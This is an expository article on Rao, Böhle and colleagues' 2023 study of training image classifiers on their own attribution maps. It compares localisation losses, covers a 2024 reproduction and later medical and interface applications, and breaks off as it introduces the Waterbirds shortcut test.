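# Guiding image classifiers with explanations: the 2023 study by Rao, Böhle, Parchami-Araghi and Schiele

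## How a classifier can be trained on its own explanations

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and scores it for each class on a fixed list, such as bicycle, cat or sofa. It learns from photographs with labels that apply to the whole picture and don't mark where an object is. If most of the bicycles in the training photographs have a rider, the network can reduce its errors by counting a person as evidence for a bicycle. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) open *Using Explanations to Guide Models* with such a classifier and ask whether training can remove its reliance on the person by correcting the network's explanations as well as its labels.

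The person in such a photograph is a spurious feature, meaning something that tends to appear with the label in the training data but is not what the label refers to. Relying on such a feature is called shortcut learning, and it fails when the feature no longer appears with the label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard example of a network that recognizes cows on grass but misses them on a beach. They explain that ordinary testing does not expose this fault because test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and contain the same coincidences. A network that detects grass can therefore score as well as one that detects cows, unless the test includes pictures of cows without grass or grass without cows.

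Later vision models have the same weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, on pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings or cues but not the object. The model reported the missing object in 56 to 65 per cent of cases.

Rao and colleagues examine a remedy called model guidance, which trains a model on its labels and, at the same time, on where its attribution maps should lie. Sukrut Rao and Moritz Böhle contributed equally to the study, written with Amin Parchami-Araghi and Bernt Schiele at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. They posted a preprint in March 2023, and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) published the work later that year under a new title, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively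 Guide Models with Explanations*. The published version puts more emphasis on efficiency and adds a result on faster training.

### Four ways to compute an attribution map

An attribution map scores each location in an image by how much it counted towards a class. Each class has its own map, so a photograph of a cyclist has one for "bicycle" and another for "person". There are different ways to compute the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

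Rao and colleagues use four methods. In the formulas below, f is the network's score for one class, and xᵢ is the value of one colour channel of one pixel.

**Input times gradient** multiplies each input value by the slope of the score at that value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This takes one backward pass through the network, but it can miss inputs that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the method assigns the input no importance, even though the input accounts for the whole rise in the score.

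**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead, accumulates the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

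Approximating the integral takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations per map, which makes guidance slow because it needs new maps at every training step. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) avoids most of this computation with X-DNNs, which are ordinary networks without bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. If the remaining operations scale with their input, as ReLU and max pooling do, doubling every input value doubles the score. The slope is therefore the same all along the line from an all-zero input to the photograph, and the integral simplifies to xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which takes a single backward pass. In the paper's test on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, dropping the bias terms lowered a ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest scores) from 92.56 to 91.12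 per cent.

**GradCAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. GradCAM adds them up with weights:

ReLU(Σₘ wₘFₘ)

Here Fₘ is the m-th feature map and wₘ is the average of ∂f/∂Fₘ over all positions in the grid. The ReLU discards negative values because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that raise the score. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe. Rao and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the photograph.

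**B-cos contributions** require a different network. An ordinary unit multiplies its weights by its input, and the result depends on the lengths of both and on the cosine of the angle between them. In the B-cos networks of Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, the weights have length 1 and the cosine's magnitude is raised to a power B, so a unit responds strongly only when the input closely matches its weights. Each layer then amounts to a matrix, itself dependent on the input, times that input. Multiplying the matrices together gives f(x) = W(x)x for the whole network, and the contribution of one input value to class c is

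[W(x)]꜀ᵢ · xᵢ

These contributions add up exactly to the network's output for the class, so the map is an exact breakdown of that output for this image. It doesn't show how the output would change if a pixel changed, because W(x) would change too.

In the main experiments, each method is paired with its own network: input times gradient with a conventional network, integrated gradients with an X-DNN, and B-cos contributions with a B-cos network. Comparing two methods therefore also means comparing two networks. Any difference between integrated gradients and input times gradient almost certainly comes from the networks, because the two formulas give the same result on an X-DNN. GradCAM adds little to the comparison because, after its last convolutional layer, a ResNet-50 only averages over positions and applies a linear step. At that layer, GradCAM therefore equals input times gradient with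 the negative values set to zero. Rao and colleagues moved the GradCAM results to their supplement.

All four methods are differentiable, which guidance requires. Gradient descent improves a network by calculating how the loss changes with each weight. When the loss includes the attribution map, this calculation works only if the map also changes smoothly enough with the weights. This excludes methods such as LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. For the same reason, Rao and colleagues had to rewrite the B-cos code, which had treated W(x) as a constant when computing gradients.

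### Right for the right reasons

Training on explanations in this form goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They call a model "right for the right reasons" only if most of its predictions are correct and the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know. In their method, a person marks the parts of each input that should not matter. The training loss adds a penalty to the classification error, equal to the squared gradient of the summed log probabilities of the classes with respect to the marked parts. Ross and colleagues penalised gradients on the irrelevant parts instead of rewarding them on the relevant ones because a relevant input can properly have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

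Their clearest test uses handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without a penalty on the squares, the network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training and 55 per cent in testing. Adding the penalty raised its test accuracy to about 96 per cent, which is what the same network achieves on ordinary digits.

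Ross and colleagues explicitly assume that constraining an explanation should change the model's behaviour if the explanation describes that behaviour faithfully. If it doesn't, training might remove a shortcut from the map while the model keeps using it. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024) found some evidence for this concern in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*. When they trained a ResNet-18 with the 2017 penalty on chest X-rays that had telltale text tags in the corners, the tags could re-emerge in the activity of deeper layers. The penalty also slowed training from 38.5 to 12.5 steps per second, because the map already contains a gradient and training has to differentiate it again.

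The 2017 network was tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Many variants of the method followed, but Rao and colleagues saw three gaps in the evidence for them. Most experiments used simple or artificial datasets, usually with only two classes. Most relied on a single attribution method, typically GradCAM. The datasets and human annotations also differed so much between papers that it was hard to tell which choices mattered, or whether any would carry over to everyday photographs. The 2023 study compares the alternatives in a common test, varying the localisation loss, the attribution method and the guidance depth, which is the layer of the network at which the attribution map is computed and trained.

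### One step of guided training

Suppose a training photograph shows two bicycles, a rider and a dog, with a bounding box around each.

1. The network scores the photograph for every class. The classification loss, binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and measures the error against the labels.
2. The training program picks at random one of the classes in the photograph, say bicycle, and computes the attribution map for it.
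3. The program builds a mask for that class, with the value 1 inside either bicycle's box and 0 everywhere else. The mask is thus the union of all the boxes for the class.
4. A localisation loss measures how badly the map agrees with the mask.
5. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total:

total loss = classification loss + λ × localisation loss

The number λ sets how much weight the localisation loss gets. At zero this is ordinary training, and as λ grows the maps become better placed but the network predicts the labels less accurately. The study compares four localisation losses, including a new one based on the EPG score, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box.

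Rao and colleagues pick one class at random at each training step because every additional map would need another backward pass. Over many steps, training covers all the classes, and at test time they evaluate the maps for every class in the picture. They use boxes because these take less work to draw than pixel-by-pixel outlines.

The network still receives the whole photograph, because the mask doesn't hide any of it. It can use the background if doing so reduces the classification loss by more than it increases the localisation loss. After training, the network classifies new photographs without any boxes.

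### Datasets, networks and the choice of models

The main experiments use PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs with 20 and 80 object classes respectively. Both already include bounding boxes, and a single photograph often contains objects of several classes. A separate experiment uses the Waterbirds dataset to test whether guidance can keep a classifier from relying on a deliberately planted shortcut.

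The networks are versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional design, and all start from weights trained on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues first trained each one further on VOC or COCO with labels alone to get a baseline. They then trained the baseline models with guidance for 50 passes through the training data on VOC and 10 on COCO. The experiments show how far guidance can redirect a classifier that has already learned its features, but they don't test guidance from the start of training.

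Rao and colleagues trained with three values of λ for each combination of attribution method, layer and localisation loss. The values differ between losses because the losses differ in size. For the new loss, they were 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005.

This procedure produces many candidate models, and choosing among them is difficult. Rao and colleagues score each candidate's classification with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They score its localisation with EPG and with IoU, which is the area where the thresholded map and the box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose, for simplicity, that three models are compared only on F1 and EPG. Model A has an F1 of 80 and an EPG of 60, model B has 78 and 70, and model C has 77 and 65. Model B beats C on both scores, so C can be ruled out. The choice between A and B depends on how much classification performance a user would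 give up for better localisation.

Rao and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They compare the candidates on validation data, keep every model that no other model beats on all the scores, and report the whole set, known as a Pareto front. This also makes the comparison of losses fairer, because a single value of λ might suit one loss and not another. If one loss's front lies wholly above another's, that loss is the better choice at any balance between the scores, at least within the range of λ they tried. Pictures of attribution maps still require a single model, and for most of these they use the model with the highest EPG score among those that lost at most five percentage points of F1.

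## Comparing four losses on everyday photographs

Training a network on its attribution maps requires defining what counts as a well-placed map. Rao and colleagues compare four losses, one of which is the EPG score with its sign reversed, so a comparison on EPG alone would favour that loss.

### Scoring a map

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced the EPG score in *Score-CAM*, a paper that proposed a new attribution method. An older test, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest value in the map falls inside the object's bounding box. Wang and colleagues used the whole map instead and calculated what share of it lies inside the box. In the form that Rao and colleagues use, the score is

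EPG = Σₚ Mₚaₚ⁺ / Σₚ aₚ⁺

Here aₚ⁺ is the attribution at pixel p, with negative values set to zero, and Mₚ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it.

Suppose a map contains 10 units of positive attribution, with 6 on the object, 1 on background inside the box and 3 outside the box. Its EPG is 0.7. This score counts background inside the box the same as the object, so Rao and colleagues also calculate an on-object EPG for photographs that have a segmentation mask, a pixel-by-pixel outline of the object. On-object EPG is the object's share of the attribution inside the box, here 6/7 or about 0.86, and ignores the 3 units outside. X-SegEPG, a stricter score from a 2024 reproduction of the study, is the object's share of all the positive attribution, here 0.6.

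IoU depends only on which pixels lie above a threshold, which Rao and colleagues choose on held-out data. A pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the strongest one in the map. A high score also requires the region above the threshold to fill the box. If all the attribution falls evenly on a quarter of the box, EPG is 1 but IoU is 0.25. IoU cannot serve as a training loss because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves the thresholded region unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero.

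### What the four losses penalise

Three of the losses come from earlier work on guidance. The L1 loss is the average difference between the map and the mask:

L1 loss = (1/N) Σₚ |Mₚ − âₚ⁺|

N is the number of pixels, and âₚ⁺ is the positive attribution divided by the largest value in the map, so the strongest pixel has the value 1. The loss is zero only if every pixel in the box has the value 1 and every pixel outside it has the value 0. Training with this loss pushes attribution out of the background but also spreads it evenly over the box, including corners that the object doesn't reach.

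Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) has the same effect inside the box:

PPCE loss = −(1/ΣₚMₚ) Σₚ Mₚ log âₚ⁺

Mₚ is zero outside the box, so attribution there adds nothing to the PPCE loss. PPCE therefore does not directly discourage a network from using the background.

RRR* generalises the 2017 penalty of Ross and colleagues from input gradients to any attribution method:

RRR* loss = Σₚ (1 − Mₚ) âₚ²

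This loss penalises attribution outside the box and does not constrain attribution inside it. Here âₚ is the signed attribution divided by the largest absolute value, so the loss penalises background that counts against a class as well as background that counts for it. The other three losses ignore negative attribution.

The new loss is the Energy loss:

Energy loss = −EPG

Its effect on each pixel follows from the formula for EPG. If T is the total positive attribution, a small increase at pixel p changes the score at the rate

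(Mₚ − EPG) / T

In the 10-unit example, this rate is +0.03 for every pixel inside the box and −0.07 for every pixel outside, so training raises attribution inside and lowers it outside. Because the rate is the same everywhere in the box, the loss does not depend on how the attribution is distributed there.

A 16-pixel image with a 4-pixel box makes the differences concrete. Lower values are better.

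| Where the attribution lies | L1 | PPCE | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one pixel inside the box | 3/16 | infinite | 0 | −1 |
| Evenly over the box | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Evenly over the whole image | 12/16 | 0 | 12 | −0.25 |
| On one pixel outside the box | 5/16 | infinite | 1 | 0 |

The Energy loss is at its optimum when all the attribution is on one pixel in the box, but L1 still penalises the three empty pixels in the box. The L1 loss for this map is 3/16, only slightly lower than the 5/16 for a map that is entirely wrong. PPCE reaches its optimum even when the attribution is spread evenly over the whole image, though such a map doesn't show where the object is.

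Later work on medical images has adapted the Energy loss. *Attri-Net* (2024) uses absolute values, so negative attribution counts too. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, apply a similar loss to GradCAM maps of chest X-rays but count only the upper half of each map's range of values. They argue that a loss requiring the map to fill the box would teach the network to spread its evidence over healthy tissue.

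### Which loss gives the best maps

The Energy loss gave the best combinations of EPG and F1 for all three network types on both VOC and COCO, whether Rao and colleagues guided the maps at the input or at the last convolutional layer. This also held for two other B-cos designs, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, and when they measured classification by mean average precision instead of F1.

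L1 gave the best combinations of IoU and F1, with few exceptions. Its advantage was clearest at the last convolutional layer. At the input, no loss noticeably improved the IoU of the ordinary networks or the X-DNNs. Rao and colleagues attribute this to noise in those networks' maps. PPCE had little visible effect on the maps.

Energy and L1 each did best on the score they resemble, so neither ranking shows that one loss is better in general. L1 may suit someone who wants maps that cover whole objects, while Energy may suit someone who mainly wants to keep attribution off the background.

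Rao and colleagues also calculated on-object EPG, a partly separate check, for the VOC test photographs that have segmentation masks. Energy beat L1 for every network type and at both layers. The Energy loss doesn't use object outlines or favour the object over the background inside the box, so its design didn't guarantee this good result. L1's poor result is largely due to its design, because it explicitly trains the model to place attribution on the background inside the box, which on-object EPG counts as an error. RRR* would have been a harder comparison for Energy, since it also leaves the inside of the box free and produced similarly sparse maps, but the published comparison covers only Energy and L1.

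Results also depended on the type of network. At the input layer on VOC, the B-cos network reached an EPG of 71.7 per cent with an F1 of 79.4 per cent. The best X-DNN reached an EPG of 62.3 with an F1 of 68.9, and the best ordinary network reached 55.8 with an F1 of 69.0. The B-cos network also had the highest EPG before guidance and gained the most from it.

These figures don't directly compare how much each network relies on the background, because each network has its own attribution method and scattered noise in a map lowers EPG whatever the network uses. When Rao and colleagues guided the last convolutional layer instead, all three types of network improved on both EPG and IoU. Much of the gap at the input may therefore come from how easily training can change each kind of map.

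### The 2024 reproduction

Four students at the University of Amsterdam repeated part of the study. Sauter, Miletić and colleagues published the results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2024 as *"Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations" - A Reproducibility Study*. They counted 480 guided models in the original experiments on VOC and COCO, counting each value of λ separately. They trained 18 of these, using only COCO for the main claims. They plot results for three network types, two layers and three losses.

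| Claim from 2023 | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Energy gives the best EPG for a given F1 | Held |
| Energy puts more of the in-box attribution on the object than L1 does | Held |
| B-cos networks do best at the input layer | Held, on EPG |
| All network types improve with guidance at the last layer | Held for Energy and L1, but not for RRR* |
| Some models gain in both localisation and F1 | Held in part, mainly for B-cos networks instead of the other two types |
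| L1 gives the best IoU | Could not be tested |

Sauter and colleagues could not reproduce the IoU claim because the published code included neither the thresholds nor the held-out images for choosing them. Their summary marks the claim as not reproducible, but they did not find a contrary result. They also had to leave out PPCE because training with it produced invalid numbers. They don't identify the cause, but it may be the logarithm in the PPCE formula, which becomes infinite when a pixel in the box has no positive attribution.

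Sauter and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they could not estimate how much the scores vary by chance, and they describe their results as indicative, not conclusive. Energy still had the best EPG in all six combinations of network and layer, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern of F1 gains is less certain, because the network types that benefited in 2023 were not the ones that benefited most in 2024.

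### Weaknesses of the EPG score

The reproduction also raises doubts about EPG as a measure. On 100 COCO photographs, each with a single labelled class, Sauter and colleagues' best B-cos model averaged 0.35 on EPG and 0.16 on X-SegEPG. Some drop was inevitable, because an object takes up no more room than its box, but on average less than half of the attribution counted by EPG was on the object.

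Their other objection is that EPG depends on the size of the box. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over a photograph has an EPG of 0.6 if the box covers 60 per cent of the image and 0.05 if it covers 5 per cent, although the map is equally uninformative in both cases. For a B-cos model on COCO, Sauter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between box size and EPG. Some of this correlation could arise because networks find large objects easier to locate.

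Wang and colleagues had anticipated both problems in 2020. They left out photographs in which the object filled more than half the frame and noted that segmentation masks would be more accurate than boxes.

Research on video shows why a score of this kind needs a baseline. *READ* (2026) measures the share of positive attribution that falls within the part of a video showing a particular step of a task. Integrated gradients scored 0.50, which might have looked like a moderate success if random maps had not scored the same. The best method reached only 0.61.

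A few extreme values can also dominate the total. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports trying a similar score on a ResNet-50 and rejecting it because plain gradient maps scored highest. Those maps did hardly better than random ones in a separate test that removes parts of the image in order of their attribution.

These weaknesses affect the ranking of the losses less than they affect absolute scores and comparisons between datasets with objects of different sizes. Rao and colleagues tested all four losses on the same photographs and boxes, so box size alone cannot explain why Energy did best. An average over all objects could still hide poor results on small ones.

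Sauter and colleagues tried to correct for size. Dividing EPG by the square root of the box's area in pixels reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.17, and they built this into a new loss:

Energy* loss = 1 − EPG / √(box area)

On VOC, a B-cos network trained with Energy* had a higher F1 but a lower EPG than one trained with Energy.

The division rebalances large and small boxes, but it also weakens the guidance overall. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the square root of the area is 100, so Energy* guides the network 100 times more weakly than Energy does at the same λ. For a box of 20 by 20 pixels, it is 20 times weaker. The reproduction lists a λ of 0.5 for both losses, which is 100 times the highest value that Rao and colleagues used for Energy in their main experiments. Weaker guidance would by itself tend to raise F1 and lower EPG, so it may explain the whole difference. Testing the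 size correction separately would require a larger λ for Energy*, so that both losses guided the network equally strongly on average. Sauter and colleagues acknowledge that λ and the exponent need further experiments.

### Why better maps can cost accuracy

Some guided models improved in both localization and classification. On VOC, one X-DNN gained 7.2 points in EPG and 1.4 in F1, and another gained 11.9 points in IoU and 1.4 in F1. Rao and colleagues compared these models with the network before guided training, so the additional training may account for part of the rise in F1.

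More often, F1 fell as localisation improved, and the reproduction found the same general pattern. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test photographs. A rider is still a useful clue to a bicycle at test time, so guidance that discourages the network from using the rider makes the task harder.

Later experiments with planted clues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) support this explanation. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a clue, such as a coloured square, that usually matched the label. Each network was tested once with the clue still matching and once with it assigned at random. Several accuracy gains in the random test came with unchanged or lower accuracy in the matching test, where the clue still helped predict the label.

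Guidance does not always reduce classification performance, however. When Faruqui and Dubey guided an EfficientNet-B1 on chest X-rays, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, and mean average precision rose from 0.635 to 0.669. Mean average precision also rose for two of their three other networks and fell from 0.539 to 0.535 for the third. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a change of setting doesn't explain the gains. Boxes give a network information that labels lack, which may help when the abnormality takes up little of the image. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

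Background can also be legitimate evidence. Sauter and colleagues illustrated this with a survey that drew 110 responses. Participants saw six pictures of cars, first cropped to the car and then in full, and judged each time whether the car was real or a toy. They changed their answer 99 times after seeing the full picture, and 80 per cent of these changes corrected a wrong answer. The surroundings supplied clues to the car's size that the crop had mostly removed. Sauter and colleagues tested people rather than networks, and they chose pictures in which they expected context to matter, so the survey doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

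## How few and how rough the boxes can be

Unlike ordinary classification, every loss in the comparison needs a person to mark where the objects are. Boxes take less work than masks, but Rao and colleagues point out that they are still expensive, especially when drawing them takes expert knowledge. They therefore tested how many boxes guidance needs and how accurate those boxes must be. They count annotated images, so their results show how much labelling a user can skip but not how much time or money that saves.

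### Guidance from 25 photographs

In the first test, all the VOC training photographs had class labels but only some had boxes. With boxes on 1 per cent of the photographs (25), guiding a B-cos network at the input raised EPG by up to 23.0 points and lowered F1 by 0.3. IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. With boxes on 10 per cent, the gains were close to those with boxes on every photograph.

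Twenty-five photographs spread over VOC's 20 classes provide very few examples of each. Much of the rise in EPG probably comes from the model learning to rely less on background in general, which carries over between classes. IoU may rise less because it also rewards filling each object's box.

Rao and colleagues raised λ to make up for the missing boxes. They trained on batches of 64 photographs, so at 1 per cent annotation a batch contained fewer than one photograph with boxes on average. This shrank the localisation loss, averaged over the batch, to about a hundredth of its usual size. For Energy they multiplied each λ by 100, to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. For L1 they used 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which are 10, 20 and 100 times the usual values.

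The figure of 25 counts only the training photographs. Rao and colleagues also need boxes on the validation photographs, because they choose which models to report partly by EPG and IoU, which can't be computed without boxes. Someone with only 25 annotated photographs could train the same models but would have trouble telling which had the best maps.

Sauter and colleagues repeated the test on COCO. A small share of boxes again improved localisation, though the trend was less clear. At 10 per cent, the models gained more in localisation and lost more F1 than the other results suggest. They think the change of dataset may be responsible, but λ could also explain it. Rao and colleagues list only one set of raised λ values for limited annotation. Multiplying λ by 100 restores the balance at 1 per cent, but makes the guidance about ten times too strong at 10 per cent. If the reproduction used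 the same λ at both levels, one would expect a larger gain in EPG and a larger loss of F1 at 10 per cent.

### Boxes that are too large

In the second test, Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10, 25 or 50 per cent during training but used the original boxes for evaluation. The B-cos networks trained with Energy scored almost the same at every size. Those trained with L1 got steadily worse on both EPG and IoU as the boxes grew. The ordinary networks and the X-DNNs showed a similar pattern.

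The difference comes from what each loss requires inside the box. Suppose the correct box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the enlarged one 150 by 150. The L1 loss reaches zero only if the attribution fills all 22,500 pixels of the enlarged box evenly. The correct box contains 10,000 of those pixels, so a network that reached zero loss would score 0.44 on both EPG and IoU in testing.

The Energy loss is at its optimum whenever all the attribution lies on the object, whichever box is used in training. The larger box removes the penalty on a strip of background around the object, but the loss doesn't reward the network for using that strip.

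The reproduction strongly supports this result. On COCO, Energy still improved localisation with boxes enlarged by 50 per cent. With L1, enlarging the boxes by just 25 per cent made some models score below the unguided baseline on both EPG and F1.

Rao and colleagues describe Energy as robust to annotation errors, but they tested only enlarged boxes, which still contain the whole object. A box that is too small or in the wrong place leaves part of the object outside, and Energy then pushes attribution away from that part. An annotator who is unsure where an object ends should therefore draw the box too large rather than too small.

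### Masks for a few images

If guidance needs so few annotated images, tracing exact outlines might become practical. Sauter and colleagues tested such outlines, or masks, on VOC with a B-cos network guided at the input. They trained one model with masks for 8 per cent of the images, about 200 photographs, and compared it with models trained with boxes for 8 per cent of the images and for all of them.

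The masks brought no improvement. The paper is inconsistent about how they compared with boxes. Its results section reports that the mask model did worse than both box models, but its discussion calls the 8 per cent masks and 8 per cent boxes comparable. Sauter and colleagues suggest that the bit of background inside a box may help classification. These were again single runs, so a small difference in either direction could be chance. The choice of score also matters, because EPG gives a model no credit for avoiding background inside the box.

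### Boxes drawn by radiologists

Medical images need expert annotators. Faruqui and Dubey used 15,000 chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which radiologists have drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They computed their Energy-like loss for each abnormality using only its own boxes, and averaged it within each abnormality before averaging across them, so that common findings don't dominate.

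The table shows the share of all attribution that falls inside the boxes at three guidance weights, where 0 means no guidance. Micro-F1 is an F1 score calculated from the pooled decisions for all 14 abnormalities.

| Network | Share at weight 0 | Share at weight 0.1 | Share at weight 1 | Micro-F1, weight 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 to 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 to 0.654 |
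| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 to 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 to 0.699 |

Most of the improvement in the maps came at the lowest weight. The rise is so large in all four networks that chance probably doesn't explain it, even with single training runs. The changes in micro-F1 are much smaller and less certain. Training and scoring both use GradCAM, so the better maps don't prove that the networks rely more on the abnormalities.

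The experiment shows that guidance works with loose medical boxes, which are often much larger than the finding, but not how few boxes would be enough. About 29 per cent of the test images contain an abnormality, and Faruqui and Dubey kept that proportion when they split the data, so roughly 3,500 of the 12,000 training images had boxes, far more than 25. Guidance helped least when a box was much smaller than one cell of the GradCAM map, because the map is too coarse to isolate such a small finding.

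### Other uses for the same annotation

An attribution loss is only one way to use masks or boxes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested some alternatives in *Where Not to Learn*. Their own method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. The loss penalises the most important region if it lies outside the object's mask, and a second term penalises later regions outside the mask if they add to the prediction.

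They compared this with two methods that use the same masks only to alter the training images. One sometimes removes the background, and the other pastes the object onto a background from another photograph. The comparison covers three networks on two datasets, with three training runs for each combination.

The attribution loss had the highest average accuracy, 68.6 per cent, against 67.6 for removing backgrounds and 67.4 for swapping them, but it came first in only three of the six combinations. For a ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, a dataset built from COCO, accuracy was 41.2 per cent with labels alone, 55.9 with the attribution loss and 56.3 with background removal. In that case, the masks account for the whole gain. Rao and colleagues compared guided networks with each other and with unguided ones, so their results can't separate the benefit of the loss from the benefit of having boxes.

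Chen and colleagues also tried boxes around buttons and other interface elements. They collected 936 single-step tasks on Android phones, each with a box around the correct target, and trained AgentCPM-GUI, a model that reads a screenshot and chooses where to tap.

| Training method | Successful clicks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.61% |
| Fine-tuning with the area outside the box sometimes hidden or blurred | 86.15% |
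| Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate clicks | 87.69% |
| Fine-tuning with the attribution loss | 89.23% |

Chen and colleagues ran each method once and call the study preliminary. The four percentages match 55, 56, 57 and 58 successes out of 65, so each score in the table may differ from the next by a single click.

### Masks that the network learns for itself

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), which Schiele also co-authored, uses class labels but no location labels. It cites the 2023 study as a way to guide models with only a small fraction of annotated images. AIM adds small subnetworks at several depths of a convolutional network. Each produces a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some positions in the feature maps and deletes the rest, and the network classifies the image from what remains. Alshami and colleagues expect this to favour features that generalise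 well, which are more likely to belong to the object.

In some experiments, a further loss term pushes the share of positions kept towards a target, such as 25 or 35 per cent. Alshami and colleagues use human-drawn outlines of the objects only afterwards, to compute EPG. Rao and colleagues compute it with boxes instead, so EPG scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, a ConvNeXt-tiny network had an EPG of 68.3 per cent and an accuracy of 87.9 per cent. One version of AIM with a 25 per cent target raised these to 76.8 and 88.6. With a 35 per cent target, the same version had nearly the same accuracy, 88.2 per cent, but its EPG was only 55.0, well below the original network's. Because accuracy barely differs between the two targets, a user who cares which parts of an image the maps highlight would still need some boxes or masks to choose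 the target, even though training requires none.

### The cost in computation

Guidance also slows training, and Rao and colleagues tried to reduce the extra time by computing the maps deeper in the network. A map at the input requires a backward pass through every layer, and training must also differentiate that pass, but a map at a deeper layer involves only the layers between it and the output.

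Rao and colleagues measured the saving for a B-cos ResNet-50 on VOC. The last column converts their speeds into training time.

| Layer where training computes the map | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.0 | 100% |
| After the first of four main stages | 1.4 | 71% |
| After the second stage | 1.7 | 59% |
| After the third stage | 2.0 | 50% |
| After the fourth stage (last convolutional layer) | 2.1 | 48% |

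Moving the map past the first stage saves the most time, and moving it from the third stage to the fourth saves almost none. The classification loss still needs a full pass through the network, which limits the saving. The speeds are relative to guidance at the input, so they don't show that guided training is faster than ordinary training.

Rao and colleagues still judged these models by their maps at the input, which show finer detail. EPG was often nearly as good as with guidance at the input, even when training used the third stage. This is probably because each position in a deeper layer draws mainly on one area of the photograph. If guidance removes the evidence at a background position there, little is left to trace back to the background pixels. Sauter and colleagues did not test this result because it would have taken too much computing time, so the only evidence for it comes from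 the original study.

Later methods reduce the computation in other ways. Faruqui and Dubey avoid differentiating a gradient in their three transformer networks by treating the weights in the GradCAM formula as constants when they compute the gradient of the guidance loss. For image classifiers, Chen and colleagues apply their loss only at every tenth training step, and only to images that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. Alshami and colleagues report that AIM increases ConvNeXt-tiny's computation per image by 2 to 16 per cent, depending on the version. Its extra layers remain in use after training, whereas a guided network requires no more computation to run than an unguided one.

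## Whether guidance corrects a learned shortcut

Waterbirds-100 is built to test whether a guided network copes better when a coincidence in its training photographs no longer holds. The VOC and COCO experiments can't test this, because their test photographs contain the same coincidences as their training photographs. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) generated Waterbirds-100 in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, as a stricter version of an older dataset. Each image is a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto another, of either forest or open water. In training, all 3,694 landbirds are on land and all 1,101 waterbirds are on water. In the test set, half of each kind are on the other background (2,255 landbirds on water and 642 waterbirds on land).

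A network can fit the training labels perfectly by recognising either the birds or the backgrounds. Rao and colleagues tested both the task of identifying the kind of bird and the task of identifying the background as land or water.

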